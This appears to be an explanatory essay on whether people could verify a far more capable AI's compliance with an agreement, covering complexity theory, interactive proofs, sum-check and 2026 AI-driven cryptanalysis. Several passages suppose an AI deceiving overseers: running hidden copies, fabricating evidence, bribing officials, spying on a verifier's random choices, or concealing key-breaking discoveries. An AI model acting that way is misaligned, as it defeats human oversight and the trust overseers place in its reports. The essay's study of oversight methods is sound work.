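# Whether weaker minds can hold stronger ones to agreements because checking is easier than finding

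## The argument and the ideas it rests on

For many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory solving problems takes, makes this observation precise. Some of its theorems describe how a weak party can test the claims of a much stronger party that it does not trust. Since about 2018, AI safety researchers have asked whether people could use such results to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A further question is whether people could use them to keep holding such systems to agreements, even if people never become as capable as the systems.

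In an imagined case, an island of 300,000 people relies on an AI system that plans its power grid, designs its medicines and writes the control software for its waterworks. The system is far better at planning and invention than all the islanders together, and no schooling or research will ever change that. It also has its own aims, for which it wants electricity and computing time, so the two sides make an agreement. The island supplies a data centre by the harbour with a fixed amount of power, and the system may use any computing time its duties don't require. In exchange, the system accepts three limits. It will install no new software at the waterworks without a proof that the software keeps chlorine within the legal range. It will run no copy of itself outside the data centre. It will not mislead the island's council on matters that come to a vote.

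A year later the system reports that it has kept every term. The islanders cannot redo its work, and none of them has the skill to carry out an ordinary audit. How they might check depends largely on the term. A machine can go through a proof about chlorine line by line. Checking the promise about copies would involve computers anywhere on earth. Nobody has a procedure for deciding whether a briefing left the council's dozen laypeople with a false picture.

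### Finding and checking

A sudoku shows the difference between finding and checking. The solver must complete a grid of 81 cells, some already filled, so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. This takes trial and error. Checking a completed grid means looking over 27 groups of nine cells, which a child who has never solved a hard puzzle can do. The child need not know how the solver worked or whether the solver is honest, because a repeated digit in any group is an error regardless of who wrote it. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses the example in its textbook to illustrate a slogan common in the field, that "verification is easier than generation".

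The completed sudoku grid is a certificate, which is evidence that lets a checker quickly confirm a claim, in this case that the puzzle has a solution. In computer science, the prover is the party that makes the claim and argues for it, and the verifier is the weaker party that decides whether to accept it. A method of checking needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. Soundness means that a cheating prover cannot get the verifier to accept a false claim, except with a small probability called the soundness error. A method needs both because a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything, or perfectly complete by accepting everything. The soundness error is zero for the sudoku, but other methods use random questions, and the verifier can shrink the error by asking more of them. A cheating prover with a 1/2 chance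 of surviving each question has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty.

Complexity theorists judge how quick a procedure is by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, written *n*. They call a procedure efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and say that it runs in polynomial time. Trying every combination typically takes something like 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ has 31 digits. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) compares the difference to reading one 400-page book versus reading every possible book of that length.

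P is the class of problems that some procedure can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions some procedure can recognise in polynomial time, however hard they may be to find. Sudoku belongs to NP if one allows ever larger grids. (A computer solves the newspaper size in a fraction of a second, so the classification matters only as the grid grows.) More exactly, a yes-or-no problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure *V* that behaves as follows:

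- if the true answer for an input *x* is yes, then there is some certificate *y*, no longer than a fixed power of the length of *x*, for which *V*(*x*, *y*) accepts;
- if the true answer is no, then *V*(*x*, *y*) rejects for every *y*.

The first condition is completeness, and the second is soundness with no error. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the same definition in terms of two machines, a prover with exponential time and a verifier with only polynomial time, and compares the verifier's role to reading a proof in a book. The reader cannot ask questions but can check the proof without them.

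The second condition gives weaker minds some hope because it covers every *y*, whether a fool or a superhuman liar wrote it. The prover's intelligence therefore does not matter. But the definition is asymmetric, because a completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, while nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove, for every unsolvable puzzle, that it has none. Promises to refrain from something raise a similar problem. The island's system has to show that no copy exists anywhere, and it cannot do that by producing one object for inspection. Interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover, overcome part of this difficulty within mathematics.

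Every problem in P is also in NP, since a verifier who can solve a problem unaided can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If it were, anyone who could efficiently recognise a solution could also efficiently find one. Aaronson compares this to a world where anyone who can appreciate a great symphony can compose one. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but no one has published a proof. Aaronson (2026) put his confidence at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a blog post of 24 November 2026. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture about how long finding a solution must take, then raised it to 96% when the same companies released proofs of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Four days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results in *Rumors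 swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, but P versus NP was still among the unsolved problems.

The argument depends less than one might expect on whether P = NP. Certificates are easy to check whether or not they are hard to find, because NP is defined by certificates that can be checked quickly. If P = NP and the proof came with a practical procedure, finding them would become easy too, for the islanders as well as for the system. That would undermine some methods of checking which, like much of cryptography, assume that certain problems are hard. These methods have only computational soundness, which lasts as long as the prover cannot solve the problem in question. Statistical soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

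### A permanent gap, and why an agreement

A capability gap is the difference between what the stronger and the weaker party can find, plan or invent. It is permanent if it never closes, though its size may change. The AI may keep pulling ahead, and people may make great progress and remain behind. Permanence matters because people on the island will never understand enough to replace a safeguard with something better, so they can't take the familiar comfort that it only has to last until then. It is a separate question whether people who will always be worse at finding, planning and inventing must also be too weak to check.

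The islanders might have preferred an obedient system, which would do whatever the council told it and be owed nothing, or one that shared their values, which would keep the water safe without a clause about chlorine. An agreement assumes less than either, because each party keeps its own aims and gives up some specified freedom in return for something it wants. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, by the economist Thompson (2025), models an extreme case, an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc that people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. In the simplest version of the model, it buys if the punishment for theft would leave it worse off than trade and if people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. The model also requires people to notice the theft, and they might not if the AI is far more capable than they are.

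### The six premises

The argument that checking gives the weaker party a hold on the stronger one can now take a definite form.

1. Checking is cheap for the claims that matter.
2. Checking stays reliable when the prover is vastly stronger than the verifier and wants to deceive.
3. The parties can put the terms of an agreement in checkable form.
4. The weaker party can obtain trustworthy evidence of the stronger party's conduct.
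5. The weaker party can block a breach or make it costly.
6. All this continues to hold while the capability gap lasts.

If all six are true of the same term at the same time, the weaker party has a lasting way to hold the stronger one to its agreements. Easy-to-check proofs about chlorine, for example, would not help the islanders if the breach they fear is an escaped copy.

No single author states the argument in this six-part form, which is a reconstruction. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro come closest in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they defend claims close to premises 1, 2 and 6, and versions of 3 and 5. However, they are writing about control, and their "contracts" bind the AI, which is not a party to them and gets nothing in return.

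To support premise 1, they point to formal proofs. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the permitted length, but a 300-line program can check any proof written in MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. The obvious doubt is that NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the contrast between finding and checking doesn't show how many of the claims people care about belong in NP.

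Premise 2 is appealing because of the idea that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. This idea is central to Tegmark and Omohundro's case, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, also counts mathematical proof among the few guarantees that may be strong enough. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat the AI as prover and the human as verifier. They object that the classical theorems do not carry over to computations that consult an oracle, which is a source of answers, such as human judgement or the web, whose inner workings the verifier cannot see. Another worry is physical. Aaronson notes that one famous method convinces the verifier only on the assumption that the prover cannot spy on the verifier's secret choices, and a vastly stronger prover might be able to do so.

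The case for premise 3 is that some terms already have an exact statement, or specification. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that will not run without a proof that the job meets a specification. The case against is that a specification describes a model of the world, and no model yet exists for a term such as "mislead the council." Where a model does exist, it can be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's remark that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

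The best reason to accept premise 4 comes from arms control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a halt to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty under which states would monitor AI chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty focuses on chips because software is hard to monitor, while most AI chips come from one designer, one manufacturer and one maker of the necessary machines. The treaty would bind states, and applying its methods to an agreement with an AI is a step added in reconstructing the argument. Even between states, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty of this kind, concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. Tegmark and Omohundro, the argument's closest defenders, also give reasons to doubt the premise. They warn that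 an adversary can easily manufacture evidence, and they list sensors with provably valid readings among the unsolved research problems.

On premise 5, a pre-action check, which a request must pass before it takes effect, could make some breaches impossible, so nobody would need to punish them. Where such a check fails, the weaker party needs leverage, meaning a way to make keeping the agreement better for the stronger party than breaking it. Thompson argues that people may have some leverage even over an AI too strong to punish, because they can move to a rival system or refuse to produce what the AI wants. He acknowledges that these restraints all fail if people can't impose credible sanctions, have no alternative to move to, and face an AI that cares little about the future.

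Premise 6 looks secure for proofs, since a correct proof checker does not get worse as provers get better, but much less secure for everything else the islanders rely on: sensors, locks, hardness assumptions in cryptography, their own usefulness to the system, and officials. A capable AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail those officials, as Tegmark and Omohundro expect it could do to people in general.

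## How much harder finding is than checking

Suppose the island's power grid has 100 switches, and its engineers have written 430 safety rules. Each rule mentions three switches, as in "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 58 is on", and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one of the three parts is true. The island needs a setting that obeys every rule. This is an instance of 3-SAT, the standard example of a hard problem in NP. Each switch is called a variable, each rule a clause, and the whole list of rules a formula.

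If the AI system proposes a setting, a clerk can check it by looking up three switches for each rule. That makes 1,290 lookups, about a day's work on paper. Without a proposal, the clerk could try all 2¹⁰⁰ settings (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), but a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them.

The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because trying every setting is the crudest way to find a solution. Once the first few switches break a rule, a good solver skips every setting that starts with them, and an ordinary laptop can usually solve a formula of this size in under a second. How much harder finding is than checking depends on the best possible method of finding, which humans may not have discovered but a far more inventive party might already have.

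### What P ≠ NP would settle

If P ≠ NP, then no method solves every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. This concerns only the worst cases as formulas grow without limit, so it could be true even if every formula an engineer ever wrote were easy to solve.

It also doesn't settle how large the gap is. A method that took *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps would not be polynomial, but at *n* = 100 it would need only about 20 trillion steps, which the computer above would finish in under six hours. Conversely, P = NP could be true because of a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps. At *n* = 100 that is 10²⁰⁰ steps, far more than trying every setting would take.

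VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that AI models proved in November 2026, shows how little such a theorem may guarantee at ordinary sizes. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table with *n* rows. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ additions and multiplications. Aaronson explains that Anthropic's proof shows every method needs at least exp(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3)) of these operations, for some constant *c*, which eventually outgrows any polynomial. If *c* were 1, the guaranteed minimum for a table with 100 rows would be about 2,100 operations, fewer than the table's 10,000 entries.

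By the start of December 2026, nobody had published a proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin report that Aaronson, the day after his post on VP ≠ VNP, wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. One natural way to prove it would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial. But Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs circuits growing even slightly faster than in proportion to the input. This lack of progress may not be much of a guide to timing, since many computer scientists had also thought VP ≠ VNP was well out of reach.

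### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would not settle how large the gap is, so theorists who needed a definite figure assumed one. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. The hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*c* · *n*) steps on the worst formulas with *n* variables. The constant might be small, but the minimum work would still grow exponentially. If *c* were 0.01, the minimum would double with each additional hundred variables.

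Hundreds of results were proved only on the assumption that ETH is true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of looking for *k* people who all know one another in a crowd of *n*. If ETH is true, no method is essentially better than checking the groups of *k* one by one.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by one of its models, that ETH is false. Anthropic released its own less than six hours later. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) with no human input. OpenAI's method decides whether a formula has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in a number of steps that is polynomial apart from the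 factor

2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)),

where *C* is a constant. The exponent is *n* multiplied by something that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below *c* · *n* for every choice of *c*. ETH says that this can't happen. The same method works when clauses have four parts, or any other fixed number, so it also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis.

Both companies supplied a version of the proof in Lean, software that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. OpenAI's Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. Other people soon found simpler arguments. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that one of these, by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, takes 18 pages and that they describe it as elementary.

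The multiplier in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. If *C* were 1, it would still be one half at *n* = 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁷⁷ variables. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the actual parameters from OpenAI's paper and found that the algorithm achieving the bound above searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits. A simpler version in the body of the paper searches exhaustively up to 2^(10¹⁰) variables. No computer could store a formula large enough for either version to save any steps over exhaustive search.

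The islanders' clerk is therefore in the same position as in September, but the refutation applies well beyond 3-SAT. Any check that takes *t* steps can read at most *t* bits of a certificate, so anyone searching for a certificate that passes can try all 2ᵗ possibilities. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) proves that one can always do better. A nondeterministic machine is an idealised computer that guesses a certificate as it goes and then checks it. The paper shows that an ordinary machine can reproduce the nondeterministic machine's verdict in 2^(*C* · *t* / √(log *t*)) steps.

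The proof cuts the machine's run into short segments and translates each one separately into a 3-SAT formula. Translating the whole check at once would produce about *t* · log *t* variables, even with the best known translation, and that increase would more than cancel the new algorithm's saving. Fitting the segments together requires knowing roughly how the machine moves around its memory between them. Nobody knows that in advance, but there are few enough patterns to try them all.

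Their result cannot extend to checks that consult an arbitrary oracle, and this limit matters for oversight. For some oracles, including almost any chosen at random, searching takes a number of steps exponential in *t*. The faster search depends on examining the check's inner workings, which is impossible with an oracle.

### What remains plausible

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It says that for every ε greater than zero, no method solves all formulas of length *L*, with clauses of any length, in 2^(*L*^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms do not refute this hypothesis, because they reduce the exponent by less than any fixed power of *n*. Even a method that refuted it with ε = 0.1 might need about 2^250,000 steps for a formula of length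 one million.

Brunner and colleagues also show that most of the results built on ETH survive under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis with a barely noticeable loss. For example, ETH implied that colouring the *n* points of an arbitrary network with three colours, so that no two linked points match, takes time exponential in *n*. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still implies that the exponent cannot be as small as *n*^0.99. They contrast this small loss with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". A section titled "Line of Succession" gives still weaker replacements in case the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails too.

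The algorithm has so far not sped up some other famous problems. Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, where the best method for *n* cities still takes about 2ⁿ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the algorithm to help. Beating exponential time for every problem in NP would require a far faster method for 3-SAT than the one OpenAI found.

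It is still reasonable, then, to believe that finding is enormously harder than checking for some problems, but it is less clear how much weight anyone should put on a particular conjecture. ETH was refuted in the same month as a conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Theorists had thought this took essentially *n*² steps. Chukhin reports that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams brought it down to about *n*^1.9992. On a list of a million numbers that saves only about one per cent, constants aside, but it is enough to make the conjecture false. The 27 years in which people failed to refute ETH turned out to be poor evidence about what a machine could find in October 2026, which is worrying for anyone who must rely on a safeguard indefinitely.

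### Cheap checking without hard finding

Whether this should worry the islanders depends on whether they are relying on checking being easy or on finding being hard. They need checking to be easy so that they can hold the system to its agreement by checking what it produces, whereas cryptography needs finding to be hard. People often confuse the two because 3-SAT and sudoku appear to illustrate both, but checking can be easy even when finding is easy too.

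If someone published a fast, practical method for 3-SAT, proving that P = NP, the clerk's check would still take 1,290 lookups. The clerk would still notice a setting that breaks rule 212.

If P = NP, the islanders would be better off in one respect, because they could check some claims for which nobody now knows a quick check. At present, if the system reports that no setting obeys all 430 rules, it may have no short certificate to offer. With the new method, they could run the search themselves and confirm that no such setting exists. P = NP would not help with other claims, including some that no computer could ever settle.

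If finding were as easy as checking, cryptography would be in serious trouble. Suppose a chlorine sensor at the waterworks attaches a digital signature to each reading. The sensor computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. If the system works out the secret key, the clerk can still check signatures as quickly and correctly as before, but the check is worthless, because a valid signature is evidence that the reading came from the sensor only while nobody else can find one.

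With the switches, by contrast, the clerk directly checks whether the setting obeys the rules, which is what the island cares about. Hardness matters when one can check only a sign of what one wants to know. Examples include signed sensor readings, sealed logs, and many of the short proofs that computers exchange, which are only computationally sound.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee that such tools are secure, because it would show only that NP contains some hard cases. A signature scheme needs one particular problem to be hard for practically every key that people generate. Basu and Sabin point out that AI could find shortcuts for the specific problems behind modern encryption even if P ≠ NP. A proof that P = NP might not break anything at once, either. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told them that almost all cryptography would then be "theoretically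 breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice", since the method might be too slow to use.

A hardness assumption has to hold for every method that exists, including methods only the other party knows, and this is a bigger problem for the islanders than for ordinary users of cryptography. If the system discovered a fast way to recover secret keys, it would have good reason not to tell them, and signatures would still pass the check. Similarly, Aaronson wrote in November that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies were withholding cryptographic discoveries, because several sources he considered reliable had told him so.

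### Cryptography in 2026

Public results show that some hard search problems are already becoming easier, at very different speeds. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two prime numbers from their product. The record for publicly factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported, people using AI coding agents broke it twice in 16 days. The second, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, used Claude to factor RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, using no new mathematics. Weis concluded that many organisations with large fleets of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, although most websites have long used keys of at least 2,048 bits. Anyone can check the factorisation by multiplying the two primes, which takes a computer a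 tiny fraction of a second.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had used a new idea to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, before anyone had deployed it. Experts had been looking for this kind of flaw, so the case is better evidence than RSA-896 that human failure to find an attack is a poor guide to whether a more capable searcher will find one.

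The reported result on elliptic curves is more fundamental, though it has had no practical effect so far. An elliptic curve has a kind of arithmetic in which it is easy to multiply a known point *P* by a secret whole number *x*, but apparently very hard to recover *x* from the result. Many signature schemes rely on this difficulty. Number theorists have long had faster-than-exponential methods for a similar problem in ordinary modular arithmetic. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), a survey from October, still stated that no general counterpart was known for elliptic curves.

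By the end of that month, Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum had posted one, an algorithm that builds on the refutation of ETH. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, that its expected running time is 2^(*C* · *b* / (log *b*)^(1/4)) for a curve over a prime field with *b*-bit numbers. The best general attacks before it took exponential time, about 2¹²⁸ operations for P-256, a widely used curve with 256-bit numbers. If *C* is 1, the new algorithm would take about 2¹⁵² operations on the same curve, so the older attacks would still be faster. Nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way.

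A second paper, from Zhejiang University, describes a version that uses no randomness, and some people on social media took it to mean that elliptic-curve signatures were broken. The engineer Satoru Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through its procedure for P-256. He found that one step alone, an exhaustive run through combinations, would take far more computation than the best existing attack. He saw no reason to lower the usual estimate of the curve's strength, but he did not rule out that a different way of doing the counting would be faster. The paper also states that Lean has checked all its theorems, but Kanno looked for public proof files to confirm this and found none.

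The US government has responded as if the trend matters more than any single result. On 2 December 2026 three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies did not see an immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA still told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Waiting is risky because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

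There is some doubt about the replacements too. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods used in several of the new standards. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices." The NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged, which may well be the right decision for an agency that can issue new guidance when the facts change. The islanders would have to keep making such decisions for ever, about problems that the other party to the agreement understands better than they do.

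Some researchers who design ways to supervise AI have begun to avoid unproven cryptographic assumptions. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, note that the compact proof systems now in commercial use, notably in blockchains, all depend on such assumptions. Citing the October results on ETH and elliptic curves, they doubt that it is prudent to rely on them for overseeing AI. Their method uses no cryptography and stays sound even if the prover has unlimited computing power, as long as the verifier can reset the prover to an earlier state and the prover remembers nothing that happened after it.

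## How a weak checker can test a far stronger prover

Written certificates work poorly for negative claims, such as the claim that no setting of the switches obeys every rule. In the 1980s computer scientists found that a verifier can get around much of this difficulty by asking the prover randomly chosen questions.

### Proving that something does not exist

Suppose the system has drawn two plans for the island's electricity network, each with 100 substations, and claims that no renaming of the substations turns one plan into the other. In mathematical terms, each plan is a graph, a set of points with lines between them, and the system claims that the two graphs are not isomorphic. If a renaming did turn one plan into the other, it would be a certificate that a clerk could check line by line. To confirm by trial that no such renaming exists, the clerk would have to rule out about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷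 of them.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, describe a much quicker test. When they published it in 1991, nobody knew of a short certificate for claims of this kind. One round goes as follows:

1. The clerk tosses a coin in private to choose one of the two plans, renames its substations at random, and sends the scrambled plan to the system.
2. The system says which plan the clerk started from.
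3. The clerk compares the answer with the coin.

If the plans differ, the scrambled plan matches only one of them, and a system with enough computing power always answers correctly. If the plans are the same underneath, a random scrambling of one looks exactly like a random scrambling of the other, so the system can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 40 times in a row is less than one in a trillion.

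The clerk can check the answers without solving the problem, because the clerk made up each question and already knows its answer. A lying system fails because the scrambled plan contains no information about how the coin landed, and no amount of intelligence can make up for that. The test stops working if the system can learn the result of the toss some other way.

### What conversation and chance add

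Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, gave the general definition of an interactive proof. An interactive proof is like a proof explained in a lecture where listeners can interrupt, while a certificate is like a proof in a book. The prover has unlimited computing power, and the verifier is limited to polynomial time. Completeness and soundness become probabilistic. In a common version of the definition, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and, whatever the prover does, accepts a false one with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the conversation and taking the majority verdict can make both error probabilities arbitrarily small.

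László Babai proposed a similar system in the same year. Babai and Moran (1988) describe it as a game between King Arthur and the wizard Merlin. Arthur admires Merlin's intellect but does not trust his word, and Merlin sees each coin as soon as Arthur tosses it. That would ruin the test with the two plans, but Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that anything provable with secret coins can also be proved with public ones, using a different protocol. The verifier therefore does not need to hide its tosses, as long as the prover cannot predict the next one.

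Conversation alone does not expand the set of claims the clerk can check. *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (Kalai, 2018) points out that if the clerk's questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could work them all out beforehand and send the whole exchange as a single document. That document would be an ordinary certificate, so the method could prove only claims in NP. The clerk must also tolerate a small risk of accepting a falsehood, because, as Goldreich and colleagues note, interactive proofs without that risk also cover only NP.

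The need for chance is a problem for an agreement meant to outlast the people who signed it, because the record of a conversation, unlike a written proof, convinces only readers who believe that the questions were random. The clerk's grandchildren could not rule out that the clerk and the system had agreed on the questions in advance. To let later generations inherit such proofs, Babai and Moran suggest having the coins tossed by someone generally trusted, or by a committee with at least one trustworthy member.

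### Catching a false count

The sum-check protocol lets a prover establish a total that the verifier could never add up. A small case shows every step. Take three switches and two rules, "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 is off or switch 3 is on":

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃).

Four of the eight settings obey both rules. The system must convince the clerk that the count is 4 without the clerk trying all eight.

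First, both sides turn the rules into arithmetic. Katz, in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*, gives the recipe. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, replace "not *x*" with 1 − *x*, replace "*a* and *b*" with *a* · *b*, and replace "*a* or *b*" with 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The two rules become the polynomial

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₂ + x₂x₃).

P equals 1 for a setting that obeys both rules and 0 for any other, so the count is the sum of P over the eight settings. The clerk can also put numbers such as 2 or 5 into P, although they don't correspond to switch positions, and the protocol depends on doing so.

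All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Because 101 is prime, two different polynomials in one unknown, with no power higher than *d*, can agree on at most *d* of the numbers from 0 to 100. So when *d* is small, a wrong polynomial from the prover will differ from the right one at almost all of these numbers.

An honest conversation has three rounds, one for each switch.

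- The system leaves x₁ as an unknown X, adds up P over the four settings of the other two switches, and sends 2X + 1. The clerk checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, 1 + 3 = 4. The clerk then picks a random number, say 2. The value there is 5, so the system must now show that the sum of P with x₁ = 2 is 5.
- With x₁ fixed at 2, the system leaves x₂ unknown and sends (2 − X)². The values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 1, which add up to 5. The clerk picks 3, where the value is 1.
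- With x₂ fixed at 3, the system sends 2 − 3X. The values at 0 and 1 are 2 and −1, which add up to 1. The clerk picks 5, where the value is −13, or 88 modulo 101.

Finally, the clerk works out P(2, 3, 5) without the system's help. It is (2 + 3 − 6)(1 − 3 + 15) = −13, which is again 88 modulo 101, so the clerk accepts.

Now suppose the system claims 5 settings. If it sent 2X + 1, the clerk would reject at once, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It must instead send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as X + 2. The table shows how the conversation might continue with the same random numbers.

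| Round | Honest message | Message supporting the false claim | Clerk's number | Honest value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 1 | X + 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | (2 − X)² | 2X² − 6X + 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 − 3X | 3 − 2X | 5 | 88 | 94 |

Each false message passes the check for its own round. But the first one commits the system to claiming that a certain sum is 4 when it is 5, so it has to send another false message. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes the same process in an earlier protocol, where one false value forces Merlin to keep cheating about smaller and smaller problems until Arthur can check one unaided. Here the last false claim is that P(2, 3, 5) is 94, and the clerk has just found that it is 88.

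The system's false claim is accepted only if the clerk happens to pick a number at which a false message and the true one agree. That number is 1 in the first round, 0 or 2 in the second, and 100 in the third. If the clerk picks one of them, the system can send true messages from then on and pass every remaining check. Whatever strategy the system uses, there is at most one such number in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, because the highest powers of x₁, x₂ and x₃ in P are 1, 2 and 1. The soundness error, which is the chance that a false claim is accepted, is therefore at most 4/101, or about 4 per cent.

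A larger prime reduces the chance of error. With a prime of 128 binary digits, that chance is below one in 10³⁷, and the clerk only has to calculate with longer numbers. If the system tried a billion false claims a day for a thousand years, its chance of ever succeeding would be less than one in 10²².

The method also handles the 100 switches and 430 rules. To show that no setting obeys all the rules, the system can claim that the count is zero and go through 100 rounds of sum-check. Each rule involves three switches, so the highest powers add up to 1,290, and with a 128-bit prime the error is below one in 10³⁵. The prime must exceed 2¹⁰⁰ anyway, or a count equal to the prime would look like zero. The system sends fewer than 1,400 numbers, and a laptop could check them in well under a second.

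### How much a prover can prove

Few experts expected interaction to achieve this much. Babai recalls that interactive proofs had seemed only slightly more powerful than certificates, and that he had found it plausible that they could not handle negative claims in general. On 13 December 1989, Lance Fortnow e-mailed about three dozen colleagues a protocol he had devised with Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. It lets a prover establish the value of a permanent, which is at least as hard to compute as any count of this kind. By Babai's account, perhaps more than a dozen people then raced to extend it.

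*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that a verifier with polynomial time can use an interactive proof to check exactly those claims that some procedure can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that such procedures can solve. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts a limited number of moves. A certificate for a winning strategy might need a reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent, but an interactive proof needs only a short conversation. The prover can also establish "no" as well as "yes", because a procedure that answers a question within limited memory settles it either way, whereas NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers.

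The theorem also shows that no single prover can convince such a verifier of claims outside PSPACE. Anyone with polynomial memory could calculate the best possible prover's chance of success by going through every possible conversation one at a time, reusing the same memory.

A verifier can check more with two provers than with one. In a multi-prover interactive proof, or MIP, it questions them separately. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP, where NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Kalai explains that the method works by cross-examination, because it is hard for a prover to lie consistently without knowing what the other was asked. For a computation of *T* steps, the verifier needs to ask each prover only one question, and the length of the questions and answers grows as a power of log *T*. NEXP is known to be larger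 than NP, so this advantage over written certificates does not depend on any conjecture.

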